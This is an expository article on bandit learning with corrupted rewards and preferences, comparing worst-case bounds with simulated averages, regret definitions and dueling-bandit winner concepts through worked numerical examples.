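# Worst-case and average-case evaluation of learners under corrupted feedback

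## Learning from rewards and preferences that may be corrupted

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. A news site picking a headline for each visitor, a doctor assigning treatments in a trial, and a shop testing prices all face this kind of problem.

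Most of the theory assumes that the feedback is accurate. Newer work assumes that someone may have altered part of it, and researchers test whether a learning algorithm can handle this in two ways. They can simulate the learner many times under an attack they wrote themselves and report the average result, or they can prove a bound on its losses that holds against every attacker of limited strength. The same algorithm can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

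### One reward per round

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic protocol, in which a learner chooses among K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. The number T is called the horizon. Each arm has a fixed probability distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, unknown to the learner. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives one reward drawn from that arm's distribution, but never sees what the other arms would have given. The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's mean reward.

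Suppose a learner chooses between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0, the first giving 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. Each pull of the second arm gives up 0.1 units of reward on average, so a learner that stuck to it for 100,000 rounds would give up about 10,000 units. A learner that does not know these probabilities has to explore (pull the arms to learn about them) before it can safely exploit (pull the arm that looks best), and it cannot use the same round for both. In a method that Slivkins calls Explore-first, the learner tries each arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the one with the higher average. If the rewards are uncorrupted and the learner tries each arm 100 times, the trials give up only 10 units, but in about 7 runs out of 100 the second arm will be ahead by luck and the learner will then lose nearly 10,000. With 1,000 trials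 of each arm, exploration gives up 100 units and the learner almost never chooses the wrong arm.

### Two options and one winner

People often can't give an option a reliable numerical score, but they can say which of two options they prefer. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) survey learning from such comparisons in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks a pair of arms in each round and observes only which one won. Instead of reward distributions, the problem has a table that gives, for each pair of arms i and j, the probability q(i, j) that i wins, with q(j, i) = 1 − q(i, j). Arm i beats arm j if q(i, j) is above one half, and the closer the value is to one half, the more duels it takes to tell the two apart. A learner that has settled on an arm can pair it with itself, which yields no information and commits the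 round to that arm. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mostly assume that the table stays constant over time. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes the most general form, in which an adversary may choose a new table every round.

The difficulty of a preference problem depends on how rewards are converted to preferences as well as on the gap in rewards. In a duel between the two arms from before, each arm draws a reward and the larger reward wins. The first arm wins outright with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the second with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and half of the duels end in a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the first arm wins with probability 0.55. Other models use a link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The common logistic link, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a difference of 0.1 into a win probability of about 0.525. This halves the margin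 over one half, so the learner needs about four times as many duels, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

### Who tampers with feedback, and when

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) motivate *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* with online advertising. A platform shows an ad, earns money if the user clicks, and has to find the profitable ads by trying them. In click fraud, networks of automated programs pose as users. One tactic is to search repeatedly for terms that bring up a rival's ad and never click on it, so that the ad seems unpopular and the platform shows a competitor's ad instead. In the two-arm example, if one in six views of the first ad came from such programs, its observed click rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as the second ad's.

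Their other main case is a service that recommends restaurants, where competitors post fake reviews. The corruption here need not be malicious, because building work next door can make a good restaurant unpleasant for a month and give the learner a run of bad feedback that reflects little of the restaurant's usual quality. In both cases, most of the data follows a stable pattern and a small part follows no pattern, and Lykouris and colleagues set out to model this mixture.

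In this model, an adversary tampers with rewards during each round. The learner first chooses a probability for each arm. The environment then draws a true reward for every arm, including those the learner will not play. The adversary sees these rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds, and may replace any of the rewards with another value between 0 and 1. The learner draws its arm only after this step, and receives that arm's reward, any changes included. A corruption budget, C, limits the total alteration over all rounds.

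*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies corrupted preferences. Its motivation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. A dishonest labeler could teach the model to rank harmful content highly. In the paper's protocol, the learner sees a context, such as a user's question, and picks two actions. The true preference label is random, with a probability that depends on the difference between the two actions' rewards. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label, then decides whether to flip the label. This adversary has more information than the one in Lykouris and colleagues' model, who knows the learner's probabilities but not which arm it will draw. The analysis assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and the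 experiments use synthetic data rather than a language model.

### Three learners

The upper confidence bound (UCB) learner tracks each arm's average reward and a margin of error, and plays the arm for which the sum of the two is highest. In Slivkins's version, the margin after n pulls is √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds, so it shrinks as the arm is pulled more. Suppose T is 100,000, the first arm has averaged 0.60 over 1,000 pulls, and the second has averaged 0.50 over 300. The upper bounds are then about 0.75 and 0.78, and UCB plays the second arm because its margin is wider. With uncorrupted rewards, every arm's true mean stays within the margin of its average in all rounds with probability at least 1 − 2/T². The usual proofs about UCB rely on this guarantee, which requires each reward to be an independent draw from the arm's own distribution, and an adversary who changes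 rewards breaks that condition.

Active arm elimination, which Slivkins calls Successive Elimination, uses the same margins but plays the arms in turn. When the whole interval around one arm's average lies below the interval around another's, the learner permanently drops the lower arm. In the two-arm example with T = 100,000, this typically happens after about 9,200 pulls of each arm, forgoing about 920 units of reward, and the learner then plays only the first arm. If altered rewards in the early rounds push the better arm's average down far enough, the learner drops that arm and, as Lykouris and colleagues point out, can never recover, since it collects no further data on it. UCB and active arm elimination are also deterministic, apart from ties, so an adversary who has seen the earlier rounds knows which arm comes next.

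Exp3, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation, does not assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. It holds a weight for each arm, draws an arm at random in proportion to the weights, and lowers the weight of arms with high losses. Because it observes only the loss of the arm it plays, it divides that loss by the probability with which it played the arm, and enters zero for the other arms. If an arm has probability 0.2 and its loss is 0.5, Exp3 enters 2.5 in the one round out of five when it plays the arm and 0 in the other four, which averages to 0.5. The estimate is right on average whatever the adversary did to the loss, provided the adversary acted before the learner drew its arm. No arm's probability reaches zero, so an arm that looked bad early on can become likely again.

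This protection increases regret, the reward lost against always playing the best arm, when no rewards are corrupted. The blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* compares the two kinds of learner. Learners in the UCB family can keep regret to the order of log(T)/Δ summed over the worse arms, but even a very brief departure from independent draws can leave them with losses proportional to T. Exp3 has regret of order √(KT log K) for any sequence of rewards, a rate that *Online Learning* (2018) also gives. Ignoring constant factors, these expressions are about 115 and 372 for the two arms at T = 100,000, and about 161 and 3,700 at T = 10 million, so the extra regret from always guarding against the worst case grows with the horizon.

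### What varies from one result to the next

Someone who runs one of these learners and adds up its losses gets a number that depends on four things.

- The instance: two arms with means 0.6 and 0.5 make a different problem from two arms with means 0.9 and 0.1, and an easier one than two arms with means 0.51 and 0.50.
- The reward noise: an arm with mean 0.6 pays 1 on some pulls and 0 on others, and an unlucky start can send the learner after the wrong arm. In a dueling bandit the winner of each duel is random in the same way.
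- The learner's own random choices: these matter a great deal for Exp3 and hardly at all for UCB.
- The corruption: which rewards or labels the adversary changed, when, and by how much.

Lykouris and colleagues treat regret as a random quantity with three sources of randomness: the rewards, the learner's choices and any randomness the adversary uses. The instance is fixed but unknown. Corruption differs from noise because the adversary can respond to what has already happened. The adversary follows a rule that maps the history of the game to a change in the feedback, and any given budget allows a huge number of such rules. Worst-case guarantees and average-case results differ mainly in how they treat the set of possible rules and the set of possible instances.

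| Source of variation | Worst-case guarantee | Average-case result |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Every instance in a stated class | One instance, or a few that the experimenter picks or samples |
| Reward noise | An expectation, or a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ | A mean over runs |
| Learner's random choices | The same expectation or probability | The same mean over runs |
| Corruption | Every adversary within the budget | One scripted attack, or a handful |

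In symbols, let L(ν, A, ω) be the reward lost on instance ν against adversary A when the chance events, meaning the reward noise and all random choices, come out as ω. A guarantee in expectation has the form

E[L(ν, A, ω)] ≤ B for every ν in the class and every A within the budget,

where the expectation runs over ω and B is the bound. A guarantee with high probability replaces the first part by P[L(ν, A, ω) ≤ B] ≥ 1 − δ. An experiment with n runs reports

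(1/n) · [L(ν₀, A₀, ω₁) + … + L(ν₀, A₀, ωₙ)]

for one instance ν₀ and one attack A₀. More runs bring this average closer to the expectation for ν₀ and A₀, and leave every other instance and attack untouched.

Preference labels give the clearest example of how much this matters. Suppose the two arms duel 100,000 times, the first arm should win about 55,000, and 5,000 labels can be flipped. If an experimenter flips labels at random, about 2,750 of the first arm's wins become losses and about 2,250 of its losses become wins. The first arm still wins 54.5% of the duels, and a sensible learner will still find it. An adversary who sees the labels, as in Di and colleagues' protocol, can spend all 5,000 flips on the first arm's wins and reduce its win rate to 50%. A guarantee for 5,000 flips against such adversaries has to cover both attacks, whereas an average over runs with random flipping describes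 only the first, however many seeds are used.

The name "worst-case" is slightly misleading, since neither form of guarantee covers the unluckiest runs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that a bound on expected regret does not show how widely single runs scatter around the expectation. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ does limit single runs, but not in the remaining fraction δ of cases. Slivkins remarks that bounds for a whole family of problems are only as good as the worst member of the family. They may be far too pessimistic if the bad instances rarely occur, and too optimistic if the real problem lies outside the family. He also describes a Bayesian alternative, which draws the instance from a known distribution and takes the expectation over that distribution as well. One can still prove guarantees for this average-case measure, though in practice nobody may know the right distribution.

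Di and colleagues support their algorithm with both a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for any adversary with at most C flips and simulations under several types of adversarial feedback. Theorists usually state bounds up to constant factors, and often up to logarithmic ones, so a bound shows how losses grow with T and C but doesn't predict how much a learner will lose on two particular arms in 100,000 rounds. A simulation can estimate that loss directly, but only for the attack it simulates.

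## Regret of a bandit learner

A proven bound and a simulated average can be compared only if both measure the same loss. Bandit researchers use the name "regret" for several measures, and on some problems one is zero while another grows every round.

### Realised, expected and pseudo-regret

Write rₜ(i) for the reward of arm i in round t, and aₜ for the arm that the learner plays. Realised regret is the total reward of the best single arm minus the learner's total:

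R = maxᵢ Σₜ rₜ(i) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

The best arm here is the one with the highest total reward in that run, which may not be the arm with the highest mean. An experimenter who simulates all the rewards can compute R, but a deployed learner can't.

R varies from run to run, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, distinguish two ways of averaging it. Expected regret is the plain mean of R over the reward noise and all random choices:

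E[R] = E[ maxᵢ Σₜ (rₜ(i) − rₜ(aₜ)) ].

Pseudo-regret takes the expectation first and the maximum afterwards:

R̄ = maxᵢ E[ Σₜ (rₜ(i) − rₜ(aₜ)) ].

Expected regret compares the learner with the arm that earned the most reward in each run, while pseudo-regret compares it with one arm that stays the same across runs. If every arm has a fixed reward distribution and nobody corrupts the feedback, that arm is the one with the highest mean, and pseudo-regret equals Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ], where Δᵢ is the gap between the highest mean and arm i's mean, and Nᵢ is the number of times the learner plays arm i.

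Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. Let Dᵢ = Σₜ (rₜ(i) − rₜ(aₜ)), so that expected regret is E[maxᵢ Dᵢ] and pseudo-regret is maxᵢ E[Dᵢ]. In every run, the largest Dᵢ is at least Dⱼ for any arm j, so E[maxᵢ Dᵢ] ≥ E[Dⱼ]. Since this holds for every j, E[maxᵢ Dᵢ] ≥ maxⱼ E[Dⱼ]. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.

Expected regret can be positive even when pseudo-regret is 0. Suppose both arms are independent fair coins that pay 1 or 0 in each of T = 10,000 rounds. Neither arm is better, so every learner has a pseudo-regret of 0 and collects 5,000 units on average. But one coin usually finishes ahead by luck. The difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √(T/2), about 71, and a mean size of about 56. The leading coin is ahead of the average of the two by half of that, so the expected regret is about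 28. With 100 fair coins it would be about 125, because the highest total among 100 coins is larger on average than the highest of two.

No learner could have avoided this loss, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give it as a reason to study pseudo-regret when rewards are random. Because of fluctuations this large, one can't in general prove a bound on expected regret better than order √T, whereas pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log T. The two measures nearly agree when one arm has a clearly higher mean, because that arm almost always has the higher total in hindsight too. With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and 100,000 rounds, the first arm's total exceeds the second's by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 220.

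Pseudo-regret and expected regret also agree if the list of rewards is fixed before the first round, because the maximum is then not random. This is why, as *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes, a pseudo-regret bound carries over to expected regret when the rewards do not depend on the learner's choices, provided the bound holds for every such list. In the two-coin example, a bound of 0 holds on average over the coin flips but fails for most of the individual lists they produce.

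Authors define pseudo-regret differently. Lykouris and colleagues define it as an expectation, as above, so it is a single number for a given learner, instance and adversary. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) defines it as Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), where μ* is the best arm's mean and μ(aₜ) is the mean of the arm played. This removes the reward noise from the score, but the sum is still random because the arms played depend on what the learner saw. *X-Armed Bandits* (2010) also uses the random version. A bound on pseudo-regret that holds "with probability 1 − δ" makes sense only for the random version.

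### Bounds that hold in most runs

A learner can miss all the available reward in half of its runs and still have a pseudo-regret of zero. Suppose an adversary tosses a fair coin before the first round. On heads, the first arm gives a reward of 1 in every round and the second gives 0. On tails, the rewards are swapped. A learner that ignores its feedback and always plays the first arm collects T on heads and 0 on tails. Its total reward always equals the first arm's. It collects T more than the second arm in half of the runs and T less in the other half, so the average difference is 0. Its pseudo-regret is therefore 0, although its expected regret is T/2.

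Lykouris and colleagues prefer high-probability bounds for this reason. Such a bound guarantees that R itself stays below a stated value with probability at least 1 − δ. Pseudo-regret lets runs with large losses cancel against runs with large negative regret, which doesn't help a platform that suffers the click fraud only once. In the coin example, no high-probability bound below T holds for any δ under one half.

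High-probability bounds on regret convert easily into bounds on expected regret. Gupta and colleagues set the failure probability δ to 1/T. Regret is at most T in any run where the bound fails, so these runs add at most 1 to the expectation. A bound on expected regret gives only a weak high-probability bound, because a mean regret of 100 could come from a regret of 10,000 in one run out of 100 and zero in the others.

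Some learners satisfy a bound on pseudo-regret but not a high-probability bound on realised regret. For Exp3, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a pseudo-regret of at most √(2KT log K), about 527 units for two arms and 100,000 rounds. They cannot prove a useful high-probability bound for it, because its loss estimates vary widely when the probability of choosing an arm is small. A variant called Exp3.P adds some uniform exploration and biases the estimates upwards. Its realised regret is at most 5.15 √(KT log(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, or about 5,300 units for δ = 0.01. Part of this tenfold increase may come from loose constants in the proof.

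For random rewards, Gupta and colleagues show that a high-probability bound on their version of pseudo-regret also limits realised regret, up to logarithmic factors. The conversion requires the bound to be at least 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The two fair coins have no gap, so the conversion correctly gives no bound for them.

### The quality of the final choice

All of the measures so far are cumulative, meaning that they charge the learner for every round. In a product test or a drug trial, the experimenter may care only about the arm that the learner recommends at the end. Simple regret is the gap of the recommended arm, and best-arm error is the probability that the recommended arm is not the best one. Lecture notes by Narang, Song and Zhang (2021), titled *Best-arm Identification in Best of Both Worlds Setting*, relate the two by an inequality:

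Δ_min · P(error) ≤ E[simple regret] ≤ P(error),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap of any worse arm. With the usual means of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that recommends the wrong arm in 7% of runs has an expected simple regret of 0.007. Best-arm error counts every wrong recommendation equally, however bad the arm, whereas simple regret weights it by its gap.

A learner can have high cumulative regret and low simple regret. One that alternates between these two arms for 10,000 rounds loses 500 units of reward, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate for as long as it runs. But by the end its averages are so accurate that it almost never recommends the wrong arm. Slivkins notes that UCB and Successive Elimination, which do well on cumulative regret, are also essentially good at recommending an arm, though specialised methods can do better in some cases.

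### Regret on one instance and on the hardest one

The size of the regret that a good learner must accept depends on the instance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi restate a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. It applies to learners that do reasonably well everywhere, meaning that on every instance they play each worse arm fewer than order T^a times for any a > 0. The condition excludes a learner that always plays the first arm, which has no regret where that arm is best and fails elsewhere. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the pseudo-regret of any learner in this class, divided by log T, is in the long run at least

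Σᵢ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*), with kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. The quantity kl(p, q) measures how quickly tosses of a coin with bias p reveal that the bias is not q.

The bound holds because the learner has to rule out the possibility that the second arm is better. If that arm's true mean were slightly above 0.6 instead of 0.5, m plays of it would still look like those of a 0.5 arm with probability of about e^(−m·kl). A learner that then abandoned the arm would lose an amount proportional to T. To keep T·e^(−m·kl) small, the learner needs about log(T)/kl plays of the arm. Here kl(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, so at T = 100,000 the learner needs about 560 plays and loses about 56 units of reward. (The bound is asymptotic, so 56 is a guide and not a strict minimum.) For means near one half, kl is roughly 2Δ², so the regret is of order log(T)/Δ.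 UCB achieves this order. Theorists call such a bound instance-dependent because it depends on the gap Δ.

Taken literally, log(T)/Δ suggests that the hardest instances are those with the tiniest gaps. But confusing two nearly equal arms costs almost nothing, and a learner can't lose more than ΔT in total. The smaller of the two amounts applies. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, without constant factors, this gives:

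| Gap Δ | Most a learner can lose, ΔT | log(T)/Δ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 115 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,151 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 11,513 | 100 |

The worst gap is Δ = √(log(T)/T), or about 0.011, where the amounts are equal. Slivkins uses this balance to derive a bound of order √(KT log T) that holds for all gaps, and more refined learners remove the logarithm. Minimax regret is the lowest pseudo-regret that any learner can guarantee across all instances, and it is of order √(KT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that it is at least √(KT)/20. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, this lower bound is about 22 units, and Exp3's guarantee gives an upper bound of 527.

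Bayesian regret is pseudo-regret averaged over a known distribution of instances, called the prior. If a learner's pseudo-regret is 100 on one instance and 1,000 on another, and the prior gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, its Bayesian regret is 109. The prior determines how much a rare bad instance affects this average, whereas minimax regret depends only on the worst instance.

### How an average can prove a worst-case bound

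A learner's regret on its worst instance is at least its average regret over any collection of instances, because a maximum is never smaller than a mean. To show that every learner does badly on some instance, it is therefore enough to find a distribution of instances on which every learner has high average regret. A single instance isn't enough because, as *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) points out, no instance is hard for every algorithm. For any given instance, some algorithm always plays the best arm.

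Yao's principle adds that only deterministic learners need to be checked. A randomised learner amounts to drawing some random numbers and then following the deterministic rule that they select. Its average regret over the instances is an average over these rules, so it can't be lower than that of the best rule. In symbols,

min over randomised learners of max over ν of E[L(ν)] ≥ min over deterministic learners of E over ν ~ P of E[L(ν)],

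for every distribution P over instances ν, where L is the loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem supplies the other half: in a finite game, some distribution P makes the two sides equal. The best worst-case guarantee then equals the Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior, so in principle this method can find the exact answer.

The √(KT) lower bound comes from such a distribution. Suppose there are two arms and 100,000 rounds. One arm has a mean of 0.50056 and the other 0.49944, and a coin toss decides which is which. The gap is about 0.0011, so a learner that always played the worse arm would lose 112 units, and one that guessed blindly would lose 56 on average. A learner that uses its feedback can improve on this, but not by much, because the rewards carry very little information about so small a gap. A lemma in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof shows that any deterministic learner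 loses at least 28 units on average over the two instances. The same bound holds for any randomised learner, so its pseudo-regret is at least 28 on at least one of the two instances.

*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) applies Yao's principle to arms whose rewards increase over time. It assigns one good reward function to an arm chosen uniformly at random from k arms and shows that every deterministic algorithm earns, in expectation, at most 3/√k of the best possible reward. Every randomised algorithm therefore has an instance on which the best possible reward is at least √k/3 times the algorithm's expected reward, a factor of 10 for 900 arms.

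Considering only deterministic learners loses no generality here, even though they do very badly against an adversary who knows their rule. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that such an adversary can force a regret of at least T/2 on any deterministic learner by assigning a loss to whichever arm it will pull next. In Yao's argument, the instance is drawn independently of the learner, so being predictable does not increase the learner's regret.

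Because a mean cannot exceed a maximum, the mean regret in a simulation is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the learner's worst-case regret. A simulation can therefore show that worst-case regret is high, but never that it is low.

### True rewards or altered rewards

When an adversary has changed some rewards, there are two sets of rewards to score the learner on. Write r̃ₜ(i) for the reward of arm i after tampering. Gupta and colleagues discuss three scores:

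- Clean regret, their main measure, uses the arms' true means: Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).
- Corrupted regret uses the rewards as the adversary left them: maxᵢ Σₜ (r̃ₜ(i) − r̃ₜ(aₜ)).
- Regret on uncorrupted rounds uses the same expression but leaves out every round in which the adversary changed anything.

Lykouris and colleagues use corrupted regret because the learner in their model receives the altered reward as well as observing it. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, because nobody wants a restaurant guide judged by fake reviews. Corrupted regret is better suited to a restaurant beside a building site, where the bad evenings should count because the noise really does spoil the meals.

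Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the scores come apart completely. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. The learner then sees two arms that each pay 1 in half of the rounds, and nothing in its feedback indicates which of them is truly better. It will play the arms in the same proportions whichever one that is. If it plays the first arm in a share s of the rounds, it loses (1 − s)T when the first arm is the good one and sT when the second is. The larger of these is at least T/2, so the clean regret of any learner is linear in T on at least one of the two instances. (This is Yao's argument again, with a prior of one half on each.)

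The adversary's total corruption in this example is about T/2, since each swap changes a reward by 1. With a smaller budget C, it can confine its swaps to the first 2C rounds. With a budget of 500, for example, it can keep the learner from finding out anything for about 1,000 rounds, which adds about 500 units of clean regret. This proves a lower bound of order C on clean regret for every learner and every C up to T/2, even if the learner knows C in advance.

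Exp3 is still guaranteed to keep corrupted regret near √T on any sequence of rewards, including this one. For example, when T = 10,000, Exp3 plays the truly worse arm in about 5,000 rounds on average, because it treats the arms alike. In the roughly 5,000 unswapped rounds, it plays the worse arm about 2,500 times and falls about 2,500 units behind the better arm. In the 5,000 swapped rounds, it also plays the worse arm about 2,500 times, but there the worse arm's reward is 1 and the better arm's is 0, so it gains those units back.

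| Score | Expected value for Exp3, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Clean regret | 5,000 |
| Regret against the truly better arm, uncorrupted rounds only | 2,500 |
| Corrupted regret against the truly better arm | 0 |
| Corrupted regret against the arm that came out ahead | about 40 |

The last value is about 0.4 √T. Like the 28 units for the independent fair coins, it arises only because the best arm is chosen after the random rewards are known. Any other learner would have the same expected corrupted regret on this instance. Exp3's guarantee is valid, but the best arm in hindsight is a weak benchmark here because, after the swaps, each arm yields about half of the good arm's true reward.

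Realised regret on the true rewards and realised regret on the altered rewards differ by at most 2C, where C is the corruption budget. Let cₜ be the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in round t, so the cₜ sum to at most C. In that round, the adversary can shift the comparison arm's reward by up to cₜ and the reward of the learner's arm by up to cₜ in the opposite direction. The difference between the two rewards therefore changes by at most 2cₜ, and the total difference over all rounds changes by at most 2C. This holds for every comparison arm, so it also holds for the best one. Replacing the true rewards with their means adds only the usual noise terms.

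For two arms and 100,000 rounds, a corruption budget of 50 means that clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 100, which is small next to Exp3's bound of 527. With a budget of 10,000, the difference can reach 20,000, so the bound on corrupted regret barely constrains clean regret. A bound of order √T on one kind of regret is therefore compatible with a bound of order C on the other, and comparing two published results first requires checking whether each measures regret with clean or corrupted rewards.

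### Adversaries that react to the learner

Corrupted regret has a further problem if the adversary adapts to the learner's actions. The formula compares the learner's total reward with an arm's total over the rewards that actually occurred. If the learner had played that arm throughout, the adversary might have responded with different rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the usual baseline as the loss of a player who secretly plays one sequence of arms while the adversary reacts to another.

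A learner can have low regret despite high losses if it is, in Arora and colleagues' words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain arm, the adversary gives every arm the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this arm will keep incurring the maximum loss, but so will every arm it is compared with, so its regret stops growing.

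Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by playing one arm from the start, including the adversary's reactions to that. If fₜ is the loss in round t as a function of all arms played so far, policy regret is

E[ Σₜ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ] − minᵢ Σₜ fₜ(i, …, i).

If the adversary ignores the learner's past choices, policy regret equals ordinary pseudo-regret. If the adversary can react to those choices without limit, no learner can keep policy regret below order T. The proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the learner's first move. It picks an arm y that the learner plays first with probability p > 0. If the learner plays y first, every arm has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise every arm has a loss of 0. With two arms, p = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is about 5,000, while always playing the other arm would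 have given a loss of 0. The learner's ordinary regret is 0 because all arms have the same loss in each round.

Policy regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds T if the adversary remembers only the last m moves. A penalty for switching arms is a common example, with m = 1. Arora and colleagues make a learner play in blocks, repeating one arm for τ rounds and then updating once on the block's average loss. The previous arm affects only the first m rounds of a block. In the rest, the adversary responds as if the learner had always played the current arm. Longer blocks reduce the share of affected rounds but leave fewer updates. If the original learner has regret R(J) over J rounds, the block version has policy regret of at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. For a learner of the Exp3 type, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants,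 that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for standard regret of order T^(1/2).

Ordinary regret is still useful against adversaries that react. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point to game theory, where an equilibrium is likewise a state in which no player gains by deviating while the others keep their strategies fixed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), however, finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret against such adversaries.

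Stochastic bandits with a corruption budget largely avoid the problem. The true rewards come from fixed distributions, so the best arm's true total is the same whatever the learner plays, and clean regret needs no correction for the adversary's reactions. The altered rewards can depend on the learner's behaviour, but if the budget C holds however the learner plays, the adversary can shift the learner's total and the total from playing one arm throughout by at most C each. Policy regret on the altered rewards is then within 2C of clean regret in expectation. The adversary that punishes the first move needs a budget of order T.

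## Regret of a preference learner

Every duel has exactly one winner, so over T rounds the arms a learner chooses win T duels in total. A learner that always pairs the two best arms gets as many wins as one that always pairs the two worst. Total wins therefore can't distinguish a good learner from a bad one, and a definition of regret must first specify which arm is best and how far the others fall short of it.

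With rewards, the best arm is the one with the highest mean. Preferences don't always produce such a ranking. Suppose three users rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and a randomly chosen user judges each duel. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each user is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives this as one reason to doubt that a single best arm exists.

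### Four meanings of "best"

Researchers have borrowed several definitions of a winner from voting theory and game theory. As before, q(i, j) is the probability that arm i beats arm j, and K is the number of arms.

- The Condorcet winner beats every other arm: q(i, j) > 1/2 for all j ≠ i.
- The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is the probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from the other arms: b(i) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ q(i, j), summed over j ≠ i.
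- A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other arms.
- A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w(i), one for each arm. An arm drawn with these probabilities wins at least half of its duels against any opponent: Σᵢ w(i) q(i, j) ≥ 1/2 for every j.

The Condorcet winner is the most natural choice, but the circle above doesn't have one. Dudík and colleagues checked how often this happens with rankers, the programs that order search results. They drew random subsets from 136 rankers in a Microsoft dataset and simulated users' clicks. The chance that a subset had a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, warn that an algorithm built to find a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if none exists, which is a problem when each comparison is a live experiment. Most work on dueling bandits still assumes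 one exists, according to *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026).

The other three always exist, though there may be ties. The proof for the von Neumann winner treats the preference table as a game in which two players each pick an arm and the winner of the duel scores a point. Neither player has an advantage, because both have the same options. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that some random way of choosing arms wins with probability at least one half against every opponent. In the circle, this means playing each arm a third of the time.

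If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner, but the Borda winner may be a different arm. Without a Condorcet winner, the Copeland, von Neumann and Borda winners can also differ. Dudík and colleagues construct five arms for which the von Neumann winner is an even mixture of the first three, while the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. The fourth arm beats three of the others but loses to the first arm 75% of the time and to the mixture about 52% of the time. Such cases seem rare in practice. In over 99.9% of the preference tables they sampled from the search data, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner.

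### An example with three options

Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each, and B beats C with probability 0.99. A is the Condorcet winner. Its Borda score is 0.51, while B's is (0.49 + 0.99)/2 = 0.74 and C's is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25, so B is the Borda winner.

Each definition of the winner has its own regret. An arm's Condorcet regret is the Condorcet winner's probability of beating it, minus one half. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) defines Borda regret as the gap between the Borda winner's score and the arm's score. Copeland regret is the gap between the share of other arms that the Copeland winner beats and the share that the arm beats. Zoghi and colleagues add the regrets of the two arms in a pair, but the table below averages them so that the columns are comparable. It shows the regret of a learner that pairs one arm with itself in every round.

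| Arm played | Condorcet regret per round | Borda regret per round | Copeland regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1 |

Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always plays A has a Condorcet regret of 0 and a Borda regret of 2,300. Condorcet regret is the same for B as for C, even though B beats C almost every time, because it depends only on duels against A. Copeland regret distinguishes B from C but ignores margins, so playing B adds 0.5 per round even though B loses only narrowly to A.

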